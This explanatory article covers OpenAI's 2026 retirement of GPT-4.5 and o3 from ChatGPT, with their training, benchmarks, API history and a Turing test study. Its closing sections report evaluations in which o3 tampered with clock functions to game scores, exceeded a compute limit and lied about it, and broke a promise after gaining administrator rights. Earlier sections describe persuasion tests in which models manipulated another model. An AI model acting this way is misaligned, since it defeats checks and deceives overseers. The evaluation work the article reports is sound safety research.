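# OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT

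## What OpenAI announced on 28 May 2026

On 28 May 2026, the American company OpenAI announced that it would remove two older AI models from its chatbot, ChatGPT. GPT-4.5, a very large conversational model released in February 2025, would be removed on 27 June 2026. o3, which was released in April 2025 and works through a problem in writing before it answers, would be removed on 26 August. Only paying customers could still choose either model, and OpenAI said few of them did.

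OpenAI announced the retirements in four sentences in its *Model Release Notes*, a help page where it logs changes to its models. It said it was "continuing to retire older models with limited usage" so that it could better serve its newer ones. It would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT 30 days after the announcement and o3 90 days after it. Until then, paid users could access both models through the model settings. The announcement said there were "no changes to the API", the separate service that lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own programs.

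OpenAI did not say how little use counted as "limited", why o3's users got three times as much notice as GPT-4.5's, or which model would take over existing conversations. When it retired the three GPT-5.1 models in March, it had named a successor to take over conversations from each. The word "continuing" refers to that retirement and a larger one on 13 February, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

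An entry about GPT-5.5 Instant appears directly above the notice, under the same date. OpenAI had made this model ChatGPT's default on 5 May (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). In the entry, OpenAI announced that it had adjusted the model's writing style, mainly to reduce long answers full of bullet points. It also announced the removal of canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking. Paid users could keep using canvas for a while by switching to an older model, until OpenAI retired that model. With the retirements in the notice, OpenAI shortened the list of older models.

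Press reports mostly followed the order of the page. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* both opened with the new writing style and then covered the retirements. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* led with GPT-4.5, describing it as the last GPT-4 model that ordinary users could still choose. It credited TechRadar with spotting what it called a quiet announcement, and noted that nothing changed for people on the free plan because they already had GPT-5.5.

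### Models, ChatGPT and the API

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how training sets those numbers. The model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its first guesses are close to random, but training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, until the guesses become good. OpenAI (2023) calls this stage pretraining. A second stage, post-training, uses much smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to make the model useful and safer to talk to.

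After training, a model's weights are a file that doesn't wear out, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the same model years later. When a company retires a model, the model still works, but the company has decided to stop allocating computers to it and to remove it from the product.

GPT-4.5 is a conventional chat model, which starts answering straight away, as The Decoder explained in *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 delivers on vibes instead of benchmarks* (2025). OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem in writing before answering, which takes longer but tends to help with mathematics, science and code.

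People outside OpenAI use its models mainly through ChatGPT or the API (application programming interface). ChatGPT is an app and website with a free version and paid monthly plans. The API lets developers write programs that send text to a model and receive its reply. Developers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. OpenAI bills and manages the two separately, as it explains in *How can I move my ChatGPT subscription to the API?*, so a ChatGPT subscription does not cover API use. ChatGPT and the API also have separate lists of models, and OpenAI can remove a model from one long before removing it from the other.

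OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the model picker, the menu where ChatGPT users choose a model, as it was in the weeks after the notice. It had three main entries: Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for harder ones, and Pro for the hardest, on the more expensive plans. Instant could also pass a difficult question to Thinking by itself, so users no longer had to know which kind of model a question needed. To find older models, a subscriber clicked "Configure" and looked under legacy models, OpenAI's name for models that it keeps available for a time after newer ones have replaced them. In companies and universities with an Enterprise or Edu plan, o3 and GPT-4.5 appeared only if an administrator had switched legacy models on for the whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These extra steps presumably account for some of the "limited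 usage" in the notice, because a model that people have to look for will have fewer users than one on the main menu.

API users, unlike ChatGPT users, can choose a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as `o3-2025-04-16` or `gpt-4.5-preview-2025-02-27`. A developer who names a snapshot gets that exact version every time, "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. Without a snapshot, a model can change while its name stays the same. According to the release notes of 28 May, GPT-5.5 Instant began to write differently in ChatGPT that day under the same name. Such changes hardly matter for casual use, but they can matter a lot to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment or a business that has tested its product against one model's behavior.

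### Four meanings of "retired"

Reports about old models use "retired" for at least four events, which can happen years apart or not at all.

The mildest is losing its place as the default, the model that answers when a user hasn't chosen one. The model can still be available to anyone who selects it. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* presented GPT-5 as the new default in ChatGPT, "replacing" GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. The wording is a little loose, since GPT-4o had been the default for most people and users had to select o3 or GPT-4.5 themselves.

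The notice of 28 May announced removal from ChatGPT, which goes further because users can then no longer select the model at all. Both models had been removed before. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that they disappeared without notice in August 2025, as each account received GPT-5. Within a week, OpenAI let paying users restore them through a switch in the settings, though GPT-4.5 was available only on the expensive Pro plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of GPT-4.5, "It costs a lot of GPUs", meaning the processors that run the models. OpenAI can therefore reverse a removal from ChatGPT, as long as it still wants to.

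Shutting down a model in the API is a separate decision from retiring it in ChatGPT, with its own dates and rules. API models are active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date, after which the standard API refuses requests to it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. Models with "preview" in their names, as GPT-4.5 had, may get as little as two weeks. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

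OpenAI's inconsistent use of "deprecated" and "sunset" makes these retirements harder to follow. In the API documentation, "deprecated" describes a model that still works, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses the word for models that had already been removed from ChatGPT. For the API, "sunset" means that a model is no longer accessible, but the "sunset period" in the May notice is the time when people can still use it.

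The last of the four is deletion of the weights, the only one that would make a model impossible to bring back. The other three don't require it. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He was writing only about GPT-4, and the May notice does not mention weights. The weights of GPT-4.5 and o3 still existed on the day of the notice, because both models were still running.

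The two models' positions on 28 May 2026 were these:

| Event | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a newer default in ChatGPT | Yes, August 2025 | Yes, August 2025 |
| Removed from ChatGPT | Not yet; due 27 June 2026 | Not yet; due 26 August 2026 |
| Shut down in the API | Yes, 14 July 2025 | No, and no date announced |
| Weights deleted | No; running in ChatGPT | No; running in ChatGPT and the API |

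### What "no changes to the API" meant

Of the two models, only o3 stayed available in the API, though accounts of the announcement often say that both did. OpenAI had already shut down `gpt-4.5-preview` there on 14 July 2025. The Decoder correctly reported that o3 would stay in the API for now and that GPT-4.5 had left it some time before.

OpenAI's statement that there were "no changes" to the API was literally correct, because GPT-4.5 was no longer in the API on 28 May. But a reader who does not know that will naturally take it to mean that both models were still there. The year's earlier retirements encouraged that reading. When GPT-4o and the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT, OpenAI told users that they would remain available through the API, and they did. After GPT-4.5 had also left ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote on its help page for Enterprise and Edu customers that the retirement "does not affect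 the API", which is also correct but likely to mislead.

Users who depended on o3 could keep using it after August by opening an API account and paying by the token. Users who depended on GPT-4.5 had no such option because the API no longer offered it. They also had less notice, 30 days compared with 90 for o3.

o3's fallback soon acquired an end date of its own. On 11 June 2026, two weeks after the notice, OpenAI told developers that o3 would shut down in the API on 11 December. The May entry in the release notes still had its original wording in August, including the sentence about no changes to the API.

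## GPT-4.5 from release to API shutdown, February to July 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" and stopped offering it to developers less than five months later. The company called the model Orion internally. Two former employees said OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). The model did not show the across-the-board improvement over GPT-4 that the name GPT-5 would have implied, so OpenAI apparently named it GPT-4.5 instead.

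OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but did not say how large it was. Kahn reported that outside experts guessed it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

### Why OpenAI built a bigger model

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes two ways to improve a model. A developer can scale up pretraining, using more parameters, text and computation so that the model learns more before it is used. Or the developer can train the model to reason in writing, which uses more computation for each answer. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 by scaling up pretraining. The two approaches complement each other because reasoning models also start out as pretrained models, and OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for later reasoning models.

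A model's prediction error in pretraining is high when it assigns a low probability to the text that comes next. Researchers found that this error falls predictably as they add parameters, text and computation. They call these patterns scaling laws, although, as Kahn pointed out, they are observations and not much like the laws of physics. Scaling laws made huge training runs easier to justify, since a company could use small models to estimate how well a big one would predict text.

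Each further gain takes more computation, however. A typical scaling law has the form `error = floor + a / C^b`, where C is the amount of training computation, the floor is the part of language that no model can predict, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the remaining error above the floor. If the first model cost $10 million to train, the next two steps would cost $100 million and $1 billion. Halving the error above the floor would take about a million times the original computation.

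Text was becoming scarce too. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a talk in which OpenAI staff discussed the model's training. A speaker said that computation had been the main limit up to roughly GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the company was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data.

OpenAI also changed the later stage of training, using new techniques that train a large model partly on data derived from smaller ones. It said these techniques made GPT-4.5 better at nuance and natural conversation. In an example from the launch post, a user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. The answer OpenAI shows for comparison is a six-point list of advice, including a study plan.

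### The results OpenAI published

The launch post put factual knowledge first. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it describes as straightforward but challenging, compared with 47% for the reasoning model o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The hallucination rate, OpenAI's term for how often a model invented an answer, was 37.1% for GPT-4.5, 44% for o1, 61.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini.

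GPT-4.5's two figures add up to 99.6%, which suggests that it almost never declined to answer. It gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined more often when it lacked the answer. o1's figures add up to 91%, so it presumably declined about one question in eleven. Futurism described GPT-4.5 as telling lies in more than one of every three answers. That is roughly right for this test, but the questions are deliberately hard, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower.

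OpenAI ran a similar test, PersonQA, on public facts about people. The system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, lists an accuracy of 78% for GPT-4.5, 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4.5 and o1 invented answers at similar rates, 19% and 20%.

OpenAI had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to measure the quality of conversation. Testers preferred GPT-4.5 for 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three sets of comparisons. This is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie.

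In an appendix, OpenAI gave scores on standard academic and coding tests, with o3-mini at its high setting:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for high-school students | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
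| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 74.4% | 69.1% | Not given |

The mathematics scores are the clearest evidence of what extra pretraining could and couldn't do. GPT-4.5 nearly quadrupled GPT-4o's score but solved fewer than half as many problems as o3-mini, a small model that worked through them in writing. The coding results are less clear. GPT-4.5 did three times as well as o3-mini on the freelance jobs, and by April OpenAI was listing o3-mini at 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 61.0% in this table. Much better models have appeared since.

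OpenAI was ambivalent about the model. In the first version of the system card, it wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", meaning that it was not at the leading edge of AI capability. Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the line hours later for no clear reason. In the card, GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

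Persuasion was an exception. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without arousing its suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and asks GPT-4o for some of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research collected more money overall.

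Sam Altman had tried to lower expectations, warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks", but he also said it was the first to feel like "talking to a thoughtful person". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of generative AI, called it "a nothing burger". Kahn judged that it appeared to lag Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released the same week.

### What it cost to use

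OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Kahn put this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o cost about $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

A developer who used GPT-4.5 to summarize a 100,000-token document, roughly the length of a novel, in 1,000 tokens paid $7.50 for the input and 15 cents for the output, or $7.65 in all. The same job cost 26 cents with GPT-4o. A second question about the document, asked soon afterwards, cost about $3.90 with GPT-4.5, because OpenAI charged half price for input it had just processed. A business summarizing 10,000 such documents would have paid $76,500 with GPT-4.5, compared with $2,600 with GPT-4o.

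In ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 was at first available only on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Altman said OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity to offer it more widely that week.

### The Turing test study

OpenAI's persuasion tests used another AI model as the target, but the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) tested GPT-4.5 on people for their paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first circulated their results in 2025, and the journal version appeared on 19 May 2026, nine days before OpenAI's retirement notice.

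The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. This three-party test is harder for the machine than a two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and has no person for comparison.

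Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

Some of the models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, with instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison the researchers included GPT-4o with the short prompt and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators chose the machine over the real person at these rates:

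| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above that in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a model can match that idea better than many humans do. They also note that the people might have done as well if told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

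Without the persona, GPT-4.5's score halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from ELIZA's. Jones and Bergen argue that the model still passes, since every AI system needs some kind of instructions and a developer could train the same behavior into it. That seems right, but people wrote the persona, and the researchers chose it as the best of five prompts in an earlier trial. Bergen made a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

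The gap between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4o's 21% is also weaker evidence of GPT-4.5's superiority than it appears, because GPT-4o was never given the persona. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and GPT-4o scored 21%. In an earlier two-party test, GPT-4o with a persona had passed as human 77% of the time.

Most interrogators also did not test intelligence in the sense Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. One of the better signs that a witness was human was that it didn't know something.

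Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 people. GPT-4.5 was no longer available through the API, so they had to use GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games and Llama over the person in 56%, which supports the general finding, but there is no 15-minute result to compare with GPT-4.5's 73%.

Other researchers have since reported mixed results with different formats and models. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticized the design of several recent tests, including Jones and Bergen's earlier one with GPT-4, and argued that the challenge for AI had moved from humanlike conversation to reasoning, abstraction and adaptability. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group conversations told AI from humans with 72% accuracy. The AI participants' messages were on average more than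 three times as long as the humans', which may have given them away; Jones and Bergen's interface capped messages at 300 characters. Speech seems harder to fake than text; human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. But in a Finnish test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), where the researchers had expected a model to struggle, judges identified their partners correctly in only 17 of 36 games, which is close to chance but a small sample.

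### The withdrawal from the API

On the day of the launch, OpenAI had warned developers that it was still evaluating whether to keep serving GPT-4.5 "in the API long-term". The model was so expensive to run that OpenAI did not consider it a replacement for GPT-4o. OpenAI asked developers to report uses for which GPT-4.5 had unique value. The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API* pointed out the risk for anyone who built an application around GPT-4.5 alone.

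On 14 April 2025, 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would turn off the model in the API on 14 July. The same post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, launched a cheaper model, GPT-4.1. OpenAI listed GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. Three months' notice was generous for a preview model by the standard of OpenAI's current policy.

OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency" (the delay before an answer). According to Techzine, a spokesperson also said the company wanted to prioritize future models. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so the novel-length summary that cost $7.65 with GPT-4.5 came to about 21 cents. GPT-4.1 could also take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4.5.

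OpenAI's case on performance was weaker. In its table, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 by 54.6% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified and by 48.1% to 36.7% on AIME. (The text of the announcement gives the SWE-bench lead as 26.6 points, but the table shows 16.6.) GPT-4.5 led on GPQA, by 69.5% to 66.3%, and on most tests of following instructions, including OpenAI's own hard set, by 54.0% to 49.1%. None of the tests measured the "creativity, writing quality, humor, and nuance" that OpenAI said developers appreciated in GPT-4.5. OpenAI promised to carry those qualities into future API models, which implied that GPT-4.1 did not fully have them.

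Many developers objected on these grounds. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), one wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their own tests but fell far short of GPT-4.5. Another preferred GPT-4.5 even for coding, where other models scored higher on benchmarks, because it seemed to grasp more of a project at once. This developer also used it to mark young people's physics and mathematics answers, and compared the withdrawal to a guitar maker taking away a vintage instrument because a new one had scored better on benchmarks.

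Several people in the thread asked OpenAI to raise the price instead. That could have helped with the cost, but OpenAI was also short of processors, and a very large model occupies many of them even when few people use it.

The analyst Chandrasekaran told TechTarget that withdrawing a model two months after introducing it was confusing, because many companies can't switch that quickly. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 had, "as expected", turned out to be "not long for this world".

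When OpenAI emailed a reminder in June of its April announcement, users of the social network X reacted as though the decision were new, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025). Ben Hyak, co-founder of the software company Raindrop.AI, called it "tragic" and said that o3 and GPT-4.5 were the models he used most every day. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had no current plans to remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

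OpenAI closed API access on 14 July as scheduled, and from then on the public could use GPT-4.5 only in ChatGPT.

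## o3 and what was learned from it, December 2024 to 2026

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 by scaling up pretraining, and o3 by scaling up training to reason in writing. It previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 with surprisingly high test scores. The o3 it released on 16 April 2025 was a different version, and it scored much lower when outsiders repeated two of the tests. Researchers have also learned a lot from o3's faults, because OpenAI let outside groups examine the model before release and later worked with one of those groups to study unfinished versions.

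### How OpenAI trained o3 to reason

OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained o3, but the general method is well known. After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.

The model attempts each problem several times, each time writing out its working, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A program called a grader scores the answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. One common version uses the rule `advantage = score − average score on this problem`. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each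 failure has an advantage of −0.25. These numbers set how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so a developer needs a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often. The weak point is the grader. It usually checks only the result, so training reinforces a trick that earns full marks as strongly as a genuine solution. Several of the faults that researchers later found in o3 probably stem from this.

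o3 writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before every answer. Developers pay for those tokens and can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In the launch post for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the computation for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per question by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. It compared this improvement with the trend that had justified ever larger pretraining runs.

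OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools. While reasoning, the model can write a search query or a short Python program, read the result and continue. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. o3 can look up utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a chart and search again if the first results are poor. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) explains that o3 also uses tools to transform uploaded images during its chain of thought. Given a blurry photo of a whiteboard, for instance, it can rotate the photo, enlarge one corner and reason from the new image.

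Tools make test scores harder to interpret. With Python, o3 got 98.4% on the 2025 edition of AIME, the math competition for high-school students. OpenAI warned readers not to compare such results with those of models that had no tools, which rules out a comparison with the 36.7% that GPT-4.5 got without tools on the 2024 edition. With web search, the models sometimes found the exact answers to test questions, so OpenAI blocked some websites and had another model read every attempt and mark the suspicious ones as wrong.

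### The December 2024 preview

The most striking result in December came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but language models had done badly, because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and remembering a lot of text doesn't help much. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs the test. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept off the public internet, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

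The preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the first setting and 57 million in the second. Both settings used roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. With about 170 times as much computation, the share of puzzles the preview failed fell by roughly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the expensive one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The figures for o3 are only estimates, since OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another model, and it has changed that model twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. Most of the current figures assume $80. (ARC Prize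 still lists $66,772 for the same 400 puzzles, apparently a leftover from a period when it used a far more expensive model's price.)

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that making GPT-4 bigger could not have achieved it. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought while a second model judged them, though OpenAI's own descriptions mention only reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He did not think o3 was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas), because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

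There were also reasons to discount the score somewhat. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. A large combination of low-compute programs from a public competition had also reached 81% on a private set of puzzles, so a high score evidently didn't require anything like o3's general abilities.

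The other famous December score came from FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written by mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve 25% of the problems, while other models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to both the problems and the solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it. These facts gave outsiders a good reason to want an independent test, though they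 are not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

### The released model scored lower

Independent tests became possible in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI confirmed between the preview and the public o3. The public o3 was a different model, accepted images as well as text, and had less computation available for each question. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses but had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although the model had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles.

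On the same kind of puzzles as in December, the public o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score was still the best ARC Prize had measured for a publicly available model. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize had introduced in March, o3 scored 1.9% at low effort, for $1.22 per puzzle, and 2.9% at medium, for $2.52.

At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 original puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize found that the easier puzzles tended to finish first, so the 37 were not a fair sample, and the 82% does not show that o3 nearly matched the preview. ARC Prize therefore kept the result off its leaderboard. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give about 30%, which is lower than o3's score at low effort and mostly reflects failed runs.

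FrontierMath showed a similar drop. In results Epoch AI published two days after the release, o3 solved about 10% of the problems, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, saw the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. But some of it may have come from a change in the test. OpenAI's result was for an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's for a later set of 290, according to the institute's page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The drop from 25% to 10% therefore doesn't measure how much weaker the released model was. Still, customers never got the model, or the amount of computation, behind the December scores.

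Both FrontierMath scores also predate the second version of the test, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. Tier 4 is a set of 43 exceptionally difficult problems that Epoch AI added after o3's preview, and it keeps 41 of them private.

Even in Tier 4, the best models were solving nearly every problem by late 2026. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* collects scores from Epoch AI's own runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% at the end of September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% a month earlier, missing only one problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, scored only 19.5% on the same problems. Epoch AI has started to use problems that were unsolved when it chose them. Its *Announcing FrontierMath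 Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

### Invented answers

OpenAI published a system card with o3, as it had with GPT-4.5. It reported that on PersonQA, the test of public facts about people, o3 invented answers to 33% of the questions, twice the 16% for o1, the reasoning model it replaced. o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than either, with 36% correct and 48% invented.

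OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produced both more correct claims and more false ones. The numbers partly support this explanation. o3's two figures add up to 92%, so it presumably declined to answer about 8% of the questions, while o1 declined about 37%. But o3 was also less reliable when it did answer, as about 36% of its answers were false, compared with about 25% of o1's. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

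According to its own system card, GPT-4.5 had answered 78% of the questions correctly, more than either o1 or o3. It had given made-up answers to 19%, far fewer than o3 but about as many as o1. Its lead in correct answers fits the idea that a very large pretrained model retains more facts, and that training a model to reason does little to supply facts it lacks.

### Gamed scores and broken promises

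OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, 15 days of access to earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini. METR gave the models tasks to complete on their own with a computer. It then estimated how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that each model completed 50% of the time. For o3, this was about an hour and a half, longer than METR had expected from earlier trends.

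METR also caught o3 gaming the scoring. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, this happened in roughly 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks than others. One task was to make a small program for a graphics processor run as fast as possible, with the score based on the measured running time. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the functions that read the clock so that they returned an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as 0 when it estimated o3's abilities.

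One would expect this behavior from a model that has learned to get high scores but not quite to do what the scores were meant to measure. The behavior appeared in 1% of attempts on average, but in 5 of 24, about a fifth, at a task that a real engineering team might well assign. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it pointed out that a model able to cheat might also be able to underperform on purpose. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, though it would not necessarily have been able to detect it there.

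Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found related problems. Its researchers gave models a goal, strongly urged them to pursue it, and watched how they responded to obstacles. In one test, a model had 100 credits of computing time, too few for its job, and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when a system administrator asked, it denied exceeding the limit and made up another explanation. In another test, o3 could get administrator rights only by promising not to use a certain tool. It promised, got the rights, and sometimes used the tool anyway.

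Apollo judged o3 unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming, and o3 schemed less than o1 in these tests. Apollo also described a smaller risk that is more relevant to ordinary users. For example, a model might mislead a programmer about a mistake and leave faulty code in place.

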